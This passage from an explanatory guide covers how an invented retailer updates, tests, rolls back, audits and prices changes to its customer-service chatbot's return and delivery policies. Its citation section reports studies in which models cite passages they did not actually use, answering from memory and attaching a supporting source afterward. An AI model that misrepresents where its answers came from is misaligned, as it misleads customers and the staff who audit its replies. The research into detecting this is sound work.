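How much of the test set to run depends on the method. After a prompt edit, the retailer should run all of it, because the model reads the changed line together with every other line. With retrieval, it can first test the search without calling the model, by checking that each question brings up the right passage and no passage for other order dates. If a question still retrieves exactly the same passages, and the prompt and model are unchanged, the change can't have affected its answer, so the question doesn't need to be rerun. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which can alter any answer, so the retailer has to run the whole set, add questions on unrelated subjects, and check that a line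 in the prompt can still override what the model has learned.

### Grading the answer and the steps behind it

A program can check dates and amounts. It might require "24 March" in the reply and reject any reply with "30 days", although this rule would also reject "You have 21 days, not 30 days". The retailer needs a person or a second model to grade replies that a simple rule can't.

A correct reply can also come from a bad procedure. Suppose the bot tells the March customer she has 21 days, but never looks up her order. The answer is right for her, but the bot would also give it to the customer who ordered on 27 February, for whom it's wrong. The test should therefore check whether the bot looked up the order, as well as what it replied.

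*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the result and the procedure separately on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking, insurance and telecoms. In one example, two bots file identical disputes over a bank transaction. The bank requires the customer to confirm the error in writing, and under US rules it must tell her this and give her the address to send the confirmation to. Only one bot gives her this information, but a test of the filed dispute alone would pass both.

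The benchmark turns each legal requirement into a "rule card", which states the requirement's source, when it applies, and what evidence of compliance should appear in the conversation record. A program checks things such as the order of events, and a language model judges the wording. A run fails if it misses any requirement, however minor.

Across 840 runs, seven models reached the right result 69% of the time, but both reached it and passed the check on procedure only 14% of the time. The ranking of the models also changed when procedure was counted. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each reached the right result in 77.5% of runs, but GLM passed both checks in 21.7% and DeepSeek in 13.3%.

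These figures depend heavily on the judge. Of the 466 runs that had the right result but failed on procedure, 329 failed only because the judge rejected them. An expert reviewed 120 runs from the judge's development and agreed with only 23 of the judge's 33 passes. Replacing the judge with a newer model changed about 8% of the verdicts on another set of runs. A retailer that uses a model as judge should have an employee grade a sample of the same replies, especially those the judge passed.

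The choice of checks also affects the result. When Yu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 submit requests itself instead of leaving that to the software, the share of runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Without the checks that applied only to direct submission, the share was 18.3%. The retailer should make sure that the old and new versions of its bot face the same checks before comparing them.

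Few shops have legal duties as detailed as a bank's, but the retailer can write similar cards for its own procedures. One might require the bot to look up the order before it states a deadline. Another might require an explicit yes from the customer before the bot records a return. A program can check the log for compliance with the first card, without a judge.

### How many correct answers are enough

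The bot can answer the same question differently each time, so one pass through the test isn't enough. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest error rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

*p*<sub>max</sub> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

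For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*.

| Trials without a mistake | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Five correct replies in a row therefore prove very little. Even 300 are consistent with an error rate as high as 1%, which would mean ten wrong answers a day if 1,000 customers a day ask about returns. A single mistake in 300 trials raises that upper limit to about 1.6%, and the retailer would then need about 473 trials in total, with only that one mistake, to bring it back to 1%.

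The formula assumes independent trials. Asking one question 300 times bounds the error rate for that question only. Thirty questions asked ten times each give 300 replies, but if the bot misreads one wording, it will probably misread it all ten times. It's better to use many wordings and run each a few times.

Repeated runs also help to locate a fault. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by taking the share *p̂* of successful runs on each task and averaging (2*p̂* − 1)<sup>2</sup> over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. If the bot gives the same wrong answer every time, a passage is probably missing or outdated, or a rule is badly worded. If it's wrong only occasionally, the text may be fine and the model may be using it unreliably.

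They also rerun tasks under changed conditions and divide the new success rate by the old one. Some runs reword the instructions, others make a lookup fail, and others change details such as the date format. The retailer should test failed lookups and changed formats. If the order system switches from "1 March" to "01/03", the bot might read it as 3 January. If the fee lookup times out, the bot should say it can't check the fee rather than guess $4.90.

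### Releasing a change in stages

Once the tests pass, the retailer can send a small share of conversations to the new version, watch for complaints, handovers and wrong answers, and then increase the share. Each customer should stay with one version for the whole conversation.

Sending a small share of customers to the new version reveals frequent mistakes quickly but rare ones slowly. If 1,000 customers a day ask about returns, a 5% share gives the new version 50 of those questions. If it answers a tenth of them wrongly, there's a 99.5% chance of at least one mistake on the first day. If it answers one in a hundred wrongly, the chance is only about 39%, and raising it to about 95% would take 300 answers, or six days. Someone also has to read the replies to notice the mistakes.

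Unlike most software changes, a policy change has to reach every customer by a set date. If the retailer began its staged release on 1 March, 95% of its customers would still hear the old terms that day. It should begin in February, with text that covers both sets of order dates. The delivery fee in the database can't change in stages, because the bot has to quote whatever the checkout charges.

The retailer can also have the new version draft replies to real questions without sending them. Employees then compare the drafts with the current bot's replies, and customers don't see the new version's mistakes. This doesn't show how a customer would have responded to a draft, so it works best for questions that need only one reply.

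### Undoing a change

If something goes wrong, the retailer needs to return to the last version that worked. What it restores depends on the method.

| Method | What to restore | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The previous text | One channel or cache keeps the faulty text |
| Retrieval | A snapshot of the index from before the change | The next scheduled check finds the faulty document and indexes it again |
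| Fine-tuning | The previous model version | The provider no longer offers it, or the current prompt doesn't suit it |

A prompt is the easiest to restore because it's a single piece of text. An index contains passages, vectors and dates, and an update may have deleted some and added others, so putting one old document back may not reproduce the earlier state. Restoring a snapshot of the index does, but it also undoes every other update made since. The retailer has to correct the source document too, and changes to a live database have to be reversed separately. Nobody can remove a single rule from a fine-tuned model's weights, so the retailer has to switch the entire model back to the old version. That can take minutes if the old version is still available, but it also removes everything else the new version learned.

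Restoring the previous version may also bring back the previous policy. If the retailer finds a fault on 2 March and restores a prompt from January, the bot will offer everyone 30 days and quote $4.90. A safer fallback is a short, tested text with the correct terms, or a switch that sends all questions about returns to a person. If each release has one number covering the prompt, index, model and software, the retailer can also restore a combination it has already tested.

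### Explaining a wrong answer

On 5 March, the bot tells the March customer that she has 30 days to send her boots back. She tries to do so on 28 March, the retailer refuses, and she complains. To find out what happened, an employee needs the following records from 5 March.

| Record | Example | Question it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, with times | "My boots came two days ago. How long do I have?" | Did she ask about this order or an older one? |
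| System prompt version | Version 48, deployed 25 February | Did the prompt still contain the 30-day line? |
| Search query and passages, with their versions | Returns page, version 6; gift guide, version 2 | Did an outdated passage reach the model? |
| Database results | Ordered 1 March, delivered 3 March | Did the bot look up the right order? |
| Model version and settings | The model fine-tuned in February | Which weights produced the reply? |
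| Software version and source of the reply | Release 112; new reply, not a stored one | Did the date filter work, and did a cache supply the answer? |

The retailer should store the database results themselves, since the same lookup may return something else three weeks later. Version numbers are enough for the prompt and the passages if an archive keeps the full text of every version. A transcript alone would prove that the bot promised 30 days, which may settle what the retailer owes the customer, but it wouldn't explain the mistake.

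With a prompt or retrieval, the employee can see in the records exactly what text the model had. If that text includes the gift guide with its 30 days, the guide is probably the source of the error, and she can correct it. If all the text gave 21 days for March orders, the model misread it or drew on its weights. With a policy that exists only in the weights, she can look up which model answered and what examples it was trained on, but she can't point to any text from 5 March as the source.

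The same records help find other customers who got the wrong answer. By 28 March, the bot has had about 280,000 conversations since the change, too many to read.

| Cause | Conversations to check |
|---|---|
| Old line in the app's prompt | Those in the app that used that prompt version |
| Outdated passage | Those in which the software retrieved that passage |
| Stored reply in a cache | Those that received that stored reply |
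| Model's weights | All those that the model version handled |

In each case, the employee can then narrow the list to customers who ordered on or after 1 March and search the chatbot's replies for "30 days", "a month" and the wrong deadlines. Retrieval usually gives the shortest list because it records which passages each conversation used. A fault in the weights gives the longest, and the employee has to rely on the wording of the replies. Some customers on the final list may still have time to return their items, so the retailer should write to them without waiting for complaints.

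### Whether a citation shows where an answer came from

Many bots add a link or a numbered reference to each answer. The model writes this citation in the same way as the rest of the reply, so it can cite a page that it didn't use. An employee who sees "30 days [gift guide]" therefore can't be sure that the gift guide caused the mistake.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced the statement. A citation can be correct but not faithful when a model writes an answer it learned in training and then attaches a passage that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalization.

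To test for this, researchers took a short phrase from a model's answer, added it to a document that the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and asked the same question again. Among the answers that repeated the phrase, 57% now cited the altered document. The test covered only one model, from 2024.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B with stricter scoring. It counted every claim and recorded a change only when the model cited the altered passage for the same claim. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, even though the original article was still there.

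This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Three versions of the model that other developers had trained to search and answer correctly did no better. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite the altered passage, because it did contain some of the answer's words after the change.

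Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the source of the answer more directly. They changed a number, usually a year, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages, then asked the question again. A model that gave the new number had used the passages, while one that gave the old number had answered from memory. Across six open-weight models, 1.2% to 15.7% of these answers came from memory. The four largest models put a citation on 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as on their other answers.

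The usual automated check, a model that estimates whether a passage supports a statement, did no better than chance at telling answers from memory apart from answers based on the text. Yet for one of the models tested, none of the 35 answers from memory matched the number in the cited passage, while 96.5% of the cited answers from the text did. For amounts and deadlines, a simple program that compares the number in the reply with the number on the cited page could therefore work better for a retailer. It would catch a bot that says "30 days" and cites a page with 21. If both numbers are 21, the comparison can't show whether the bot read the page. That will become clear at the next policy change, when a bot that answers from memory will keep saying 21.

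A chatbot should be less likely to answer from memory about a retailer's own terms than about well-known facts. For facts that Qwen2.5 7B could state without any passages, 13.2% of its answers came from memory, compared with 2.9% for facts it couldn't. Fine-tuning the model on the retailer's terms would probably remove that advantage.

Khan and Bhuyan, and Abbas and colleagues, tested only small models. *Cited but Unused* found higher rates in larger models of the same family, but its largest had only 14 billion weights. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) gives weaker evidence about a newer model, GPT-5.5, which it tested on scientific questions. The model was good at identifying relevant documents but scored only 0.417 out of 1 on an automated measure of how well the cited text supported its answers. That measure doesn't show what the model actually used.

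The retailer can apply the same number test to its own records. The employee rebuilds the context from 5 March, runs it 50 times with the same model version, and finds that the bot says "30 days" in, say, 18 runs. She then changes the gift guide's 30 to 33 in a test copy. If the bot starts saying 33, it's taking the answer from the gift guide. If it keeps saying 30, the answer comes from somewhere else.

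Deleting the gift guide would be a weaker test because another passage or the model's weights might supply the same "30", leaving the answer unchanged even if the guide had caused it. In *Cited but Unused*, methods that removed one passage at a time scored 0.54 to 0.67 at telling whether an answer came from the model's memory or the retrieved text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The number test does require the original model, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time of the complaint.

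### Tracing an answer to its training data

If the "30" came from the weights, the next step is to look for the training examples that put it there. Training-data attribution tries to estimate how much each example contributed to an answer. One approach, influence functions, estimates how the loss on an answer *q* would change if a training example *z* counted slightly more:

influence(*z*, *q*) = −∇*L*(*q*)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*)

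∇*L* is the direction in which changing the weights increases the loss on that text fastest, and *H* describes how the total training loss curves around the current weights. A strongly negative value means that giving the example more weight during training would make the answer more likely. *H* is too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so developers use approximations.

The result is a ranked list of training examples that may have influenced the answer. It can't establish that one example caused the answer, because hundreds of similar examples may each have contributed a little. The only direct test is to remove the listed examples, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, and even then some of the difference may come from randomness in training. The calculation also requires access to the model's weights, which providers of closed models don't give. And "30 days"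 may come from other shops' terms in the model's original training data, which the retailer can't examine.

With a few thousand examples of its own, the retailer will learn more from a plain text search. If the search finds 40 that say "30 days" without an order date, someone should correct them before the next training run, whether or not they caused this mistake. The retailer therefore has to keep the exact set of examples it used for each model version.

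### What the law requires companies to keep

Record-keeping duties depend on the business and the country. FINRA, which oversees securities brokers in the United States, applies its existing rules to chatbots. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists supervising chatbot communications with investors and retaining the chat sessions as securities law requires as effective practices. A chatbot's output may count as correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication, depending on the audience. Plyler (2025) notes in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms Use of GenAI* that each type needs appropriate review and retention.

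FINRA is less strict about technical records. Its list of things that firms "may want to consider" includes storing prompts and outputs, and tracking which model version was in use and when. A broker could therefore keep every conversation and still be unable to explain a wrong answer. FINRA's guidance doesn't apply to a shop that sells boots, but the optional list is a sensible minimum for one.

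The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether someone can get credit, to log events automatically. A bot that answers questions about returns and delivery normally isn't high-risk. According to Kingsley Napley (2026), the high-risk duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and generally to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

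The Act's transparency duties, in Article 50, do apply to ordinary chatbots. Most of these duties have applied since 2 August 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules*, 2026). People who talk to a chatbot must be told that it's an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty doesn't require a retailer to keep conversations, but a retailer that wants to show it complied should keep a dated copy of the notice in its chat window.

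Privacy law can limit how long a company keeps conversations, because they contain names, addresses and orders. The retailer might restrict who can read the records and keep them for as long as customers can bring a claim over a purchase. The records would be complete except for payment details, which aren't needed to explain a return deadline.

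## What one update costs

Changing the return window and the delivery fee takes staff time, computing and testing. The retailer can also lose money if the chatbot gives customers the old terms in the meantime.

cost of an update = drafting + building + testing + wrong answers during the update lag

Drafting is the staff time needed to word the new policy and, with fine-tuning, to prepare training examples. Building is the cost of getting the change to the model, by processing an edited prompt, re-indexing a document or training new weights. Testing covers the model calls and the time an employee spends reading the replies. The last term is a product:

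wrong answers = days of lag × questions per day × share answered wrongly × average cost of a wrong answer

The retailer also pays to carry its policies in every request, even in months when none of them change:

running cost = calls × policy tokens per call × price per token

Unless stated otherwise, the prices below come from the providers' November 2026 price lists. The traffic and library size are those of the invented retailer. The staff hours, the wage of $40 an hour and the cost of a wrong answer are assumptions, which a company should replace with its own figures.

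### Carrying the policies in every request

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens, and OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives the same price for GPT-6.2 Sol. If every prompt included the whole 60,000-token library, the retailer's 30,000 daily calls would contain 1.8 billion tokens of policy, which would cost $3,600 a day.

Caching cuts that bill. Both providers charge $0.10 per million tokens for text they have recently processed and can reuse, a twentieth of the normal price, so the library costs $180 a day. Writing the library to the cache costs $2.50 per million tokens, or 15 cents each time. Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes by default, and each use renews it for free. The retailer's bot makes a call about every three seconds, so the cache should rarely expire. Even a new write every five minutes would add only $43 a day.

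Calls that miss the cache are the bigger risk, because the retailer pays 25 times as much for the library on each one as on a call that hits it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes its automatic caching as "best effort" and warns that even an identical prompt may miss. OpenAI stores caches on individual machines. The retailer averages 21 requests a minute, and above 15 some may go to a machine without a copy.

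| Calls that hit the cache | Daily cost of the library |
|---|---|
| 100% | $180 |
| 99% | $223 |
| 95% | $396 |
| 90% | $612 |
| 0% | $4,500 |

*At Sonnet 5.5's prices, if every miss writes the whole library to the cache again.*

The retailer can end up in the last row by mistake if its software writes the exact time at the top of the prompt. Almost every prompt then differs from the first line onward, and the retailer pays to fill a cache that it never reuses. The time should go after the policies. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a related mistake, in which the developer marks the end of the reusable text after a timestamp instead of before it.

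On GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI places the contents of the request's "instructions" field after the conversation and always bills them at full price. A library in that field would cost $3,600 a day, while the same text in an opening developer message could cost $180. A developer reported in the OpenAI forum post *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes* that about 40,000 tokens of fixed text never hit the cache on an earlier model and cost roughly ten times what was expected. That is one user's account, but it's a good reason to check the cache hit rate after every release.

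Short prompts can cost more than longer ones because OpenAI's newer models cache only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens. At 30,000 calls a day, an 800-token prompt would cost the retailer $48 a day, while one extended to 1,024 tokens with useful examples would cost about $3.

### What an edit does to the cache

If the retailer changes "$4.90" to "$5.90" on the first line of the prompt, the provider has to process everything after that point again, including the rest of the library. Anthropic arranges each request as tool definitions, then the system prompt, then the conversation, and a change at one level also invalidates the cache for the levels after it.

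The new cache write costs 15 cents. If several calls arrive before the first response begins, the retailer pays for a write on each one. The provider also has to reprocess open conversations, which adds 35 cents if there are 70 of them with 2,000 tokens each. The whole edit should cost the retailer about a dollar at most, so the cache is no reason to postpone a correction or save up several changes. OpenAI lets a company fill the cache in advance, so that the first customer after midnight doesn't wait longer for a reply.

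### When retrieval is cheaper than the whole library

Suppose retrieval adds 3,000 tokens to each call, about three of the retailer's documents. That comes to 90 million tokens a day, or $180 at the uncached price, which is exactly what the cached library costs. The break-even size is

library size = retrieved tokens × normal price / cached price

With these prices, it's 3,000 × 2 / 0.10, or 60,000 tokens. The retailer's library happens to be exactly that long.

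The break-even threshold has risen quickly because providers have increased their discounts. When OpenAI introduced caching for GPT-4o in 2024, it charged half the normal price for cached text, which would put the threshold at 6,000 tokens. In September 2026, it charged a tenth of the normal price for GPT-6 Sol, which would put the threshold at 30,000. So older advice about how large a library can get before it needs a search system is out of date, at least on cost.

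The calculation still leaves out that the provider can cache retrieved passages too, since they stay in the conversation. If the same 3,000 tokens appear in all three calls of a conversation, the retailer pays to write them to the cache once and read them twice. That lowers the daily cost of retrieval from $180 to $81 and the break-even point to 27,000 tokens.

OpenAI also charges $2.50 per 1,000 searches for its hosted document search, or $25 a day at one search per conversation. If the model needs an extra call to write the query, with 2,000 tokens of input and 50 of output, that adds about $45 a day. Retrieval then costs $151 a day, and the break-even rises again, to about 50,000 tokens.

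Retrieval saves this retailer at most about $100 a day if the cache works well. Accuracy could easily matter more. In the much harder banking test by Shi and colleagues, models did worse when the prompt contained every document than when they used search.

The choice of model affects cost more than the choice between these two methods. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.01 per million cached tokens. At those prices, the cached library would cost $18 a day, and retrieving 3,000 uncached tokens would cost $9. But Anthropic charges five times as much for every token in a Haiku prompt longer than 100,000 tokens. If the library grew from 90,000 tokens to 110,000, its daily cost would rise from $27 to $165, even with perfect caching.

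### Drafting, building and testing

Re-indexing a document costs almost nothing. OpenAI charges $0.02 per million tokens to turn text into vectors with *text-embedding-3-small* and $0.13 with the more capable *text-embedding-3-large*. Even with the larger model, the retailer could process its entire library for less than a cent.

Providers usually charge for training by the token. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI* gives the number of billed tokens as the tokens in the examples times the number of passes over them. If the retailer trains on 2,000 conversations of 500 tokens each and makes three passes, it pays for 3 million tokens. OpenAI charges its remaining fine-tuning customers $25 per million tokens for GPT-4.1, so the run would cost $75. Small open-weight models are far cheaper to train. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, a post on cloud company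 Beam's blog, gives a price of $0.44 per million tokens for Qwen3-8B on Tinker, a training service, so the same run would cost $1.32 there.

Liu and colleagues' more thorough method can produce 125,000 simulated cases for a single policy. If each case is 500 tokens long, training on all of them once would cost about $1,560 at OpenAI's price or $27.50 at Tinker's.

Staff time costs more than most of these runs. We assume that writing the new policy takes half an hour with any method. Fine-tuning also requires an employee to check 600 new or altered example conversations, which takes ten hours at a minute each. Running the 300 test questions costs about $10 in model calls. Reading the results takes an hour after a prompt edit or a document change, but four hours after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can change any answer.

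| | System prompt | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | $20 | $20 | $420 |
| Building | $0.15 | Under $0.01 | $75 |
| Testing | $50 | $50 | $170 |
| **Planned change** | **$70** | **$70** | **$665** |

Staff time makes up more than 85% of each total, so these results depend mainly on the assumed hours and very little on published prices. A retailer can replace the assumed hours with its own figures by timing its next ten changes.

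The business should also budget for reviewing its documents between policy changes. If an employee spends 20 minutes on each of the 60 documents every quarter, the reviews take 80 hours a year and cost $3,200 at $40 an hour. Fine-tuning requires this work too, because someone has to write the training examples from a correct text.

### What a day of wrong answers costs

If the bot keeps giving the old terms after midnight on 1 March, the cost depends on how many customers ask, how many act on the answer and what the retailer does for them afterward. All the figures in this table are assumptions.

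| | Delivery fee | Return window |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who ask each day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who get a wrong answer | 100% | 50% (the rest have February orders) |
| Share of those who act on it | 40% place an order | 5% return something after day 21 |
| Cost when they do | $1, to honor the old fee | $20, to accept a late return |
| **Cost per day of lag** | **$400** | **$500** |

The total is $900 a day, or $37.50 an hour. With a nightly check of the documents, the lag could reach 27 hours, and the wrong answers would cost about $1,013, more than 14 times the cost of the rest of the update. With a signal sent on publishing, the lag was six minutes, which would cost less than $4. A developer who spends two days setting up that signal would probably recover the expense the first time it prevents a long delay. If the retailer publishes the dated rule in February, this part of the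 cost is zero for every method.

The retailer can't publish early if the change is unexpected. For example, if someone notices a mistake in the return rule, the bot keeps giving wrong answers while employees draft and test the correction.

| | System prompt | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | 1.5 hours | 1.6 hours | 2 days |
| Wrong answers | $56 | $60 | $1,800 |
| **Unplanned change** | **$126** | **$130** | **$2,465** |

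The average wrong answer in this example costs 60 cents, but some will cost far more. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02 over one wrong answer. The estimate also counts only the retailer's own losses. If the retailer had extended its return window from 21 days to 30 and the bot still said 21, some customers would keep items they could have returned. A company should count those customers' losses too, because the error would save the retailer money and give it little financial reason to correct the bot quickly.

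### How many changes fine-tuning can absorb

Fine-tuning removes policy text from every request but makes each change more expensive. It stops paying off when

changes per month = monthly saving on policy text / extra cost per change

A planned change costs $665 with fine-tuning and $70 with the other methods. How much fine-tuning saves depends on which method it replaces and on what the provider charges to run the tuned model. In 2024, OpenAI charged 1.5 times the normal price for a tuned GPT-4o and twice the normal price for a tuned GPT-4o mini. A 2025 version of Google Cloud's price page listed tuned models at the same price as the originals.

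For the second column below, we assume each call also contains 2,000 tokens of other text and a 100-token reply. These tokens cost $150 a day at Sonnet 5.5's normal prices, so a tuned model at 1.5 times the price would cost an extra $75 a day.

| What fine-tuning replaces | Break-even at the normal price | Break-even at 1.5 times the price |
|---|---|---|
| Whole library, uncached ($3,600 a day) | 181 changes a month | 178 changes a month |
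| Whole library, cached, or uncached retrieval ($180 a day) | 9 | 5 |
| Retrieval with cached passages ($81 a day) | 4 | 0.3, or about one every three months |

If the trained bot answered equally well, fine-tuning would therefore be cheaper than a cached library at two planned changes a month. If all the changes were unplanned, the break-even point at the normal price would drop from nine changes a month to about two.

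Comparisons with an uncached prompt make fine-tuning look far better than it is. Wang and colleagues estimate that companies' policy prompts contain about 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and customers' questions 50 to 200, so the policy costs 20 to 250 times as much as the question. If caching cuts the policy's price to a twentieth, the policy costs 1 to 12.5 times as much as the question.

Extra wrong answers could wipe out the rest of the saving. At 60 cents each, 300 wrong answers a day, or 3% of the retailer's conversations, would cancel a saving of $180. If the share of conversations with mistakes is three percentage points higher with fine-tuning than with a cached prompt, the retailer loses money even if its policies never change. This gap is plausible, since Qwen3-32B completed 2 to 6 percentage points fewer requests with Liu and colleagues' added training stage than with the policy in its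 prompt.

A company may also have to train again because its provider retires a model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, including customers' tuned versions, on 14 January 2027, and its remaining fine-tuning customers can't start new training jobs after 6 January. A retailer with a tuned GPT-4.1 would have to train and test a model elsewhere, even if its policies stayed the same. Microsoft lists 31 March 2027 as the retirement date for deployments of one GPT-4o version. Prompts also need occasional maintenance. OpenAI is closing its service for stored prompts on 30 November 2026 and tells companies to move the text into their own code, and prompts need retesting whenever the model changes.

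### When the assumptions change

A small shop has 5,000 tokens of policy and 100 conversations a day, for a total of 300 calls. Sending the full policy with every call would cost $3 a day uncached. Conversations are about 14 minutes apart on average, so a five-minute cache would usually expire between them. Anthropic's one-hour cache costs $4 per million tokens to write, but with five writes a day the total would be about 25 cents a day. Retrieving 3,000 uncached tokens per call would cost $1.80 a day. Keeping the full policy in a cached prompt is therefore cheapest, and the shop doesn't have to maintain an index. Fine-tuning would save the shop about $7.50 a month, so the extra $595 for a single change would take more than six years to recover.

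The ranking is different for prices that change every hour. If a store sells 5,000 products and each price takes 20 tokens, the full list adds 100,000 tokens to the prompt. Reading it from the cache would cost $300 a day, and rewriting it every hour would add $6. A database lookup that adds 50 tokens to each call would cost $3 a day. The store already has to update that database for its checkout, so keeping the bot's prices current takes no extra work. Fine-tuning every hour would cost $1,800 a day at OpenAI's training price and about $32 at Tinker's, but nobody could test each version before the next one was due. Editing the prompt by hand would also be too expensive, since 24 edits at $70 each in staff time come to $1,680 a day.

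A 100-token rule that changes only every two years costs the retailer 30 cents a day in a cached prompt, or $219 over the two years, so training it into the model wouldn't recover the extra $595. But if the entire library is that stable, removing all 60,000 tokens from the prompt would save $131,400 over the same period, enough to pay for many training runs, including ones forced by a model's retirement.

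Even then, the saving depends on using an expensive model. With Haiku 5.5 and uncached retrieval, the policy text costs $9 a day, which is all the retailer would save by training its policies into the weights. Fifteen extra wrong answers among 10,000 conversations, at 60 cents each, would cancel that saving.
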